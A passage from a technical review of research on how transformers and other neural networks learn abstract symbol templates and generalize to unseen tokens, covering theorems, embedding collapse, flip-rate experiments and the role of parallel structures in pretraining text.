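| Small GPT without feed-forward blocks | 99.9 | 71.2 | 33.5 | 0.7 |
| Encoder-decoder transformer | 85.7 | 63.4 | 18.3 | 0.5 |
| Mamba | 91.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 64.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Convolutional network | 47.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

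The first two networks are decoders, like most language models. The encoder-decoder transformer has a separate part that processes the whole prompt in both directions. Mamba and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and keep a summary of the earlier ones. The convolutional network combines neighbouring tokens.

The small GPT had six layers with one attention head each. It went through its training set about 110 times and learned the familiar kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Removing its feed-forward blocks did not hurt its performance and may have helped it handle extra slots, which fits the idea that filling a template mostly involves moving symbols around.

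The transformers' errors on longer fillers may come mainly from questions with more filler symbols than any in training. Four-slot questions had at most 16 filler symbols in training, but they have 28 when each filler has seven symbols. One-slot and two-slot questions then have only 7 and 14, which is within the trained range. If the three kinds of question were equally common, a network that failed only on the four-slot questions would score 67%, and the three transformers scored between 63% and 71%. This is a guess, because the scores combine all three kinds.

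The small GPT made more errors with seven slots. It made almost no errors with up to four, so something about going beyond four must have caused the errors at seven. An equal error rate in every slot can't explain them, although it fits GPT-4's errors on long templates.

All six trained networks failed on upper-case fillers. The hand-built network got every upper-case prompt right, and GPT-4, which had never trained on this dataset, got 54% right. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that their trained networks had learned something tied to particular symbols rather than an abstract pattern. The networks may instead have learned a fairly general rule but had poor embeddings for the upper-case strings. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the network's input, and its unembedding is the vector the network uses to score it as a possible output. Knowing what a network needs to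 handle a symbol it has never seen would help tell these explanations apart.

### A theorem about unseen symbols

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a certain kind of transformer can learn rules that don't depend on the names of symbols. The setting differs from in-context learning because a prompt never introduces a new template. The network learns a fixed set of templates during training, and the test uses the same templates with new symbols.

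Their templates are strings of ordinary tokens and wildcards, each of which stands for exactly one token. Different wildcards must get different tokens, and no wildcard may get a token that the template already contains. The template $\alpha\alpha\beta$`ST` therefore matches `QQRST`. It doesn't match `QQQST`, where both wildcards would be `Q`, or `QQSST`, where $\beta$ would be `S`. These restrictions serve the same purpose as the ban on repeated symbols in the Templatic Generation Task.

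The simplest example is the same-or-different task, in which the template $\alpha\alpha$ has the label $+1$ and $\alpha\beta$ has the label $-1$. A network might be trained on `AA`, `BB`, `AB` and `BA`, then tested on whether it labels `CC` as $+1$ and `CD` as $-1$. It could fit the training data either by learning the same-or-different rule or by memorizing the four strings.

The theorem bounds the network's error on any string $x$ that matches a template $z$, including strings made of unseen symbols:

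$$|\hat f(x) - f_*(z)| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}} .$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the network's output, $f_*(z)$ is the template's correct label, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta-e^{-cn}$. The constants $C$ and $c$ depend on the templates and the network's settings, but not on $n$ or $\rho$.

$\rho$ measures the diversity of the symbols. It is one divided by the highest probability that any particular token fills a wildcard in any of the templates. With $m$ equally likely symbols, a given symbol appears in an $\alpha\beta$ string with probability $2/m$, so $\rho = m/2$, or 50 for 100 symbols. Halving the second term requires going from 100 to 400 symbols, and adding examples built from the same 100 symbols can't achieve this. The formula is only an upper bound, so an actual network might do better.

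The theorem assumes that the set of templates is finite, that no string matches two of them, and that each ends with the same special token. The transformer has one layer of unlimited width, and training changes only its final output weights, leaving the rest at their random starting values. The proof uses a cosine activation function for convenience, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues expect most others to work. Developers train language models very differently, so the theorem is best read as showing that attention makes the relevant information available even before the attention weights are trained.

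That information is which positions contain the same symbol. For two-symbol strings, it looks like this:

$$\texttt{AA},\ \texttt{CC}: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \texttt{AB},\ \texttt{CD}: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Attention computes something similar when it compares two positions, and renaming the symbols doesn't change the matrix. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a network made only of feed-forward layers. In a classical MLP, each position has its own input weights, so nothing connects a `C` in the first position with a `C` in the second. If `C` and `D` never appeared in training, the network has no basis for treating `CC` differently from `CD`. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they train on.

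Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extended the theorem to classification with the logistic loss, which is closer to how language models train. They also found $\rho$ too crude a measure of diversity. Collisions can hurt generalization. A collision occurs when two training examples happen to share a symbol, which makes them look more alike than their templates alone would. Two $\alpha\beta$ examples collide with probability 38% if there are 10 symbols and 4% if there are 100. But two training sets with the same symbol frequencies and number of collisions can still lead to different results, because the effect also depends on which examples collide and which templates they come from. The number of symbols in a dataset is therefore only a rough guide to how well a network will generalize.

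### Producing a symbol that was never an answer

In the same-or-different task, the network only has to output a number, but in a template task it has to output the new symbol itself. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that this is a separate difficulty. They consider the simplest case, in which the input is one symbol and the correct output is the same symbol. The network trains on `A`, `B` and `C` and then has to copy `D`.

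An attention head adds $W_O W_V h_j$ to the residual stream, where $h_j$ is the vector at the position it reads from. For the head to copy `A`, training has to adjust the matrix $W_O W_V$ so that it maps `A`'s embedding to something close to that embedding. Random embeddings are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so an adjustment along `A`'s embedding has almost no effect on `D`. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that at the start of training, the loss on an unseen symbol stops improving as the embedding dimension grows, so larger networks are worse at this task.

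They propose two small changes to each head:

$$W_Q^\top W_K \;\to\; W_Q^\top W_K + aI, \qquad W_O W_V \;\to\; W_O W_V + bI,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ and $b$ are trainable numbers. The first change adds $a\,(h_i \cdot h_j)$ to the attention score, which makes it easy to attend to identical symbols. The second adds $b\,h_j$ to the output, which makes it easy to copy whatever the head attends to. Training on `A`, `B` and `C` raises $b$, and the same $b$ then works for `D`.

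In experiments, these changes reduced the data needed for template tasks by about a factor of ten. They also slightly improved a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, lowering its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 16.83 to 16.40 with only 288 extra parameters. Some heads in the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already had matrices with a strong diagonal, much like an added multiple of $I$. Pretraining on text may therefore teach a network part of what the modification adds directly.

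### Embeddings that collapse

The modification is not enough when a problem contains several unseen symbols. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. B?". The networks had to write out their reasoning before answering, which required them to both distinguish the symbols and reproduce them. The vocabulary included 100 tokens that never appeared in training.

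The unembeddings of those 100 tokens became nearly identical. Since none of them was ever a correct output, training lowered all their scores in much the same way. Lazić and colleagues prove that under gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, the vectors $W_i$ and $W_j$ of two unseen tokens satisfy

$$\lVert W_j^{(t+1)} - W_i^{(t+1)} \rVert \;\le\; \bigl(1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p\bigr)\, \lVert W_j^{(t)} - W_i^{(t)} \rVert .$$

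Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength, $r$ is the maximum length of the vectors that the network feeds into its output layer, and $p$ is the highest probability it gives to either token on the training data. As the network learns never to produce these tokens, $p$ approaches zero. Once $r^2p$ is below $\lambda$, the factor is less than one and the two vectors move closer at every step.

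Weight decay can't be the whole cause, because the unembeddings also became similar in runs without it. Another likely cause is that training adds nearly the same vector to all of them. These networks, like many language models, used the same vectors for input and output, so unseen names also became hard to tell apart when the network read them.

Lazić and colleagues then varied how they trained the embeddings. They also tried "copy attention", a set of heads that add the embeddings of attended tokens directly to the network's output. It is similar to the change that Boix-Adserà and colleagues proposed.

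| Embeddings during training | Copy attention | One unseen name | All names unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | no | fails | fails |
| Trained normally | yes | succeeds with enough different names in training | fails |
| Frozen at their random starting values | no | generalizes | generalizes |
| Frozen at their random starting values | yes | generalizes, more accurately | generalizes, more accurately |

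Resetting the embeddings to new random values every 100 steps also worked, with either enough names or copy attention. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) had found that such resets preserve in-context learning for rare and unseen tokens, and the collapse helps explain why.

The same effect appears in real language models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, the unused tokens' embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest model, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as names, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

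These experiments show that a network can fail on new symbols because of its embeddings, even when its architecture and data allow it to learn a general rule. They don't quite show that the failing networks had learned the rule. Freezing the embeddings also prevents a network from storing facts about particular names in them, which may push the other layers towards a more general solution.

The upper-case strings in the experiment by Smolensky and colleagues are different because the networks had seen them and had to produce them in the echo prompts, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. But the networks also learned a misleading pattern from those prompts, where an upper-case string always stands alone, with no delimiter beside it except `Q`, `A` or a full stop. They could have learned to treat upper-case strings as a separate kind of symbol with its own rule.

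The small GPT got fewer than 1% of all the prompts right. If the nine combinations of slot number and filler length were equally common in the test, about 11% of the prompts had a single slot with a one-symbol filler. Those prompts are very close to echo prompts and require little more than copying one symbol past some punctuation, so the small GPT apparently failed even on them.

A researcher could distinguish between the explanations by freezing everything in the trained network except the upper-case embeddings, training those on a few templates, and testing the network on other templates. If the network succeeded, the frozen weights must already have contained the rule. If it failed, they were probably tied to the lower-case strings.

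### Li and Webb's experiments on variety

Li and Webb measured how the variety of training data affects what a network learns. They trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the ABA and ABB task, with one example per prompt and no separators. Given `iac ilege iac ks ixe`, the network should continue with `ks`.

Their main test was the role swap described earlier. At the example's third item, let $\hat e_A$ be the average residual stream over 1,000 ABA prompts and $\hat e_B$ the average over 1,000 ABB prompts with the same tokens. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the residual stream $z$ there to

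$$z \leftarrow z - \hat e_A + \hat e_B$$

in every layer, and did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of test prompts for which the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means that the network represents the distinction in a similar way whatever the tokens are. Like the tests on large models, it can't separate an item's role from the whole rule.

| What varied | Little variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
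|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 100 | 5% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks trained on 200 prompts memorized them and failed on new ones.

In the second experiment, the networks did succeed on new prompts. Li and Webb restricted some tokens to role A during training and an equal number to role B. When every token had only one role, a network could get the right answer by learning each token's role. To check for this shortcut, Li and Webb swapped the two groups of tokens at test time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed this reversed test when every token had been restricted to one role. Networks with larger vocabularies passed it no matter how many tokens had been restricted, so restricting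 every token didn't always prevent networks from learning the rule.

(The 98% in the table presumably comes from one of the larger vocabularies or a later point in training, since the same unbiased task gave only 5% with 100 tokens.)

The effect of vocabulary size makes sense if one counts the possible examples. With $V$ tokens, there are $V(V-1)$ ways to choose the first two items and two possible rules. Li and Webb used 2 million training prompts for each vocabulary size, so an average example occurred this often:

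| Vocabulary | Possible examples | Average occurrences in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | close to 100% |
| 10,000 | about 200 million | 0.01 | close to 100% |

With 50 tokens, a network could memorize which rule each example follows and still get new prompts right, because only the cue would be new. With 10,000 tokens, it would almost never see the same example twice, so the only practical way to find the rule is to compare the items. Memorizing examples is only one possibility for the early solution, because Li and Webb describe that solution in terms of simple token statistics and don't identify it exactly.

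The tasks with two rules and ten rules also differed in pattern length. The two rules were patterns of three items, and the ten were patterns of five, such as ABCBA and AABAB. Longer patterns have more possible examples, which might account for part of the increase from 5% to 95%.

Separate evidence suggests that task variety matters, though. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer linear functions from examples. As the training functions became more diverse, the networks switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for all linear functions.

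### A late change of strategy

Li and Webb normally measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, they also kept training long after that. Accuracy barely changed, but the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching the accuracy threshold. With 500 tokens or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together.

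This resembles grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize. Here, however, the networks with the small vocabularies already answered new prompts correctly before the change, so accuracy alone would not have shown that they had switched to a different solution.

A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the first phase. With the same 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96% when it reached the accuracy threshold, compared with 0% for the 12-layer network. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution. However, it took longer than the 12-layer network to solve the task.

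Longer training doesn't always help. In the logic experiments by Lazić and colleagues, networks with copy attention trained on 600 or 2,400 names could at first handle one unseen name but later lost this ability. Only the network trained on 9,600 names kept it. Longer training can improve a network's rule for the tokens it trains on while making its embeddings for unused tokens worse.

### Applying the rule by rotation

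Li and Webb's networks had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They applied the rule by rotating the residual stream at the final position.

The tensor products introduced at the start of this report give a simple picture of this. Suppose the final position stores the cue `ks ixe` as

$$T = r_A \otimes \texttt{ks} + r_B \otimes \texttt{ixe}, \qquad r_A = (1,0), \quad r_B = (0,1),$$

and the output layer always reads whatever is stored along $(0,1)$. Under ABB, this gives `ixe`, which is correct. Under ABA, the network first turns the role vectors by 90 degrees, so that $r_A$ becomes $(0,1)$. The output layer reads the same place as before but now finds `ks`.

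Li and Webb tested this account with linear classifiers. They trained a classifier on prompts that followed one rule to predict whether the cue's first token was the right answer. Under that rule, this is the same as predicting the token's role. Under the other rule, role and answer no longer match, so they tested the classifier on those prompts to see which of the two it had learned to predict. Its predictions matched the role every time in the first five layers and the answer every time in the last five. The results for the two layers in between were mixed.

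A rotation works well with two items and two rules, but it is less clear how it would extend to templates with many slots and fillers of different lengths. Li and Webb suggest that the missing heads might form only if training included a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Using one example per prompt may matter too, since the network then has no predictions from different examples to combine.

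### Is attention essential?

Li and Webb also used a vocabulary of 10,000 to test three variants of the transformer, each without a feature that seems useful for processing symbols. The first gave each position its own feed-forward weights, the second made the queries, keys and values identical, and the third replaced the dot product in attention with a small learned network. The first two had flip rates of 100%, like the ordinary transformer, and the third reached about 90%.

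More surprisingly, a plain MLP with no attention reached 100% accuracy in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 steps, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate fell as tokens became tied to one role, just as the transformer's did. MLPs also succeeded on a second task that required linking people with attributes. Given `Alice friendly Bob tall Bob`, the network should answer `tall`. Swapping the internal identifiers of the two pairs changed the answer every time in both the MLP and the transformer.

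These results come from a different test than the proof that MLPs fail on unseen symbols, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Li and Webb apparently drew their test tokens from the training vocabulary, so only the combinations were new. Their MLP also used one embedding table for all positions, so a `C` entered the network as the same vector wherever it appeared. This may make repeated symbols easier to detect than in a classical MLP with separate weights for each position. A researcher could test the MLP on the harder problem of unseen symbols by training it with frozen random embeddings and then giving it tokens that it had never seen.

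The layout of the task also favours an MLP. Every prompt has five tokens, and each role has a fixed position, so the network can learn to compare the third token with the first and second. In Swap, the fillers vary in length, and matching symbols can be almost anywhere. Attention can compare any two positions with the same weights, while an MLP would have to learn the comparison separately for each pair of positions.

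The networks that Smolensky and colleagues trained fit this interpretation. On prompts with longer fillers, all three transformers got more than 60% right, whereas the convolutional network and Mamba, which have no attention, got less than 1% right. But the LSTM had attention and scored zero. The networks also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

The claim that a network needs attention to represent abstract roles is therefore probably wrong, but it is still plausible that attention makes those roles much easier to use when symbols can move around. The flip rate can't be used to choose between these claims for longer templates, because it measures whether a representation affects the answer, not how the network computes it. Li and Webb don't establish how their MLP does this.

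### Repetition and parallel phrases in ordinary text

Language models don't train on ABA patterns or random templates, so they must learn to use the prompt from some property of ordinary text. Stephanie Chan and colleagues proposed an early explanation in 2022. They found that in-context learning emerged when the training data had many rare classes of item and were bursty, meaning that an item that appeared once in a sequence was likely to appear again nearby. Natural text has both properties. For example, a surname may be rare overall but appear twenty times in one article.

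According to Lazić and colleagues, Chan's group also found that networks could learn from context and store facts in their weights at the same time if a few classes were common and most were rare. This agrees well with Li and Webb's results on vocabulary. A network can memorize what usually goes with a common item, but for a rare one, often only the surrounding text is useful.

Repetition by itself mainly rewards copying. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) examined parallel structures, which are closer to templates. These are pairs of phrases in the same text that have a similar form but different words, such as "she poured the tea" and "he sliced the bread". Removing them from the training data lowered accuracy on in-context tasks by 51.1% relative to the original, averaged across model sizes, while removing random tokens lowered it by 1.5%. Parallel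 structures also had a larger effect than repeated word sequences or long-range dependencies.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary text teaches models to fill templates, since the second phrase in each pair is in effect a new case of the first. It doesn't show that the models learned to fill them with arbitrary symbols. In natural phrases, a filler's meaning and part of speech also help predict what comes next, and a model could rely on those instead of the phrase's form.

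*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) controls repetition more precisely by separating how often `A` recurs after a pair such as `A B` from how reliably `B` follows it again. Earlier measures of burstiness only recorded whether a stretch of text contained any repetition. The distinction matters for templates because their delimiters recur often but are not reliably followed by the same token.

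However, adding more repetition can weaken a model's other abilities. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) studied linear-attention models, which need less computation than standard transformers but tend to be poor at retrieving earlier material. Training them only to copy improved their retrieval but made them worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore kept the usual training objective and inserted varying numbers of repeated sentences into otherwise normal data. At a repetition rate of 10%, the share of tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier occurrence rose to 2.86%.
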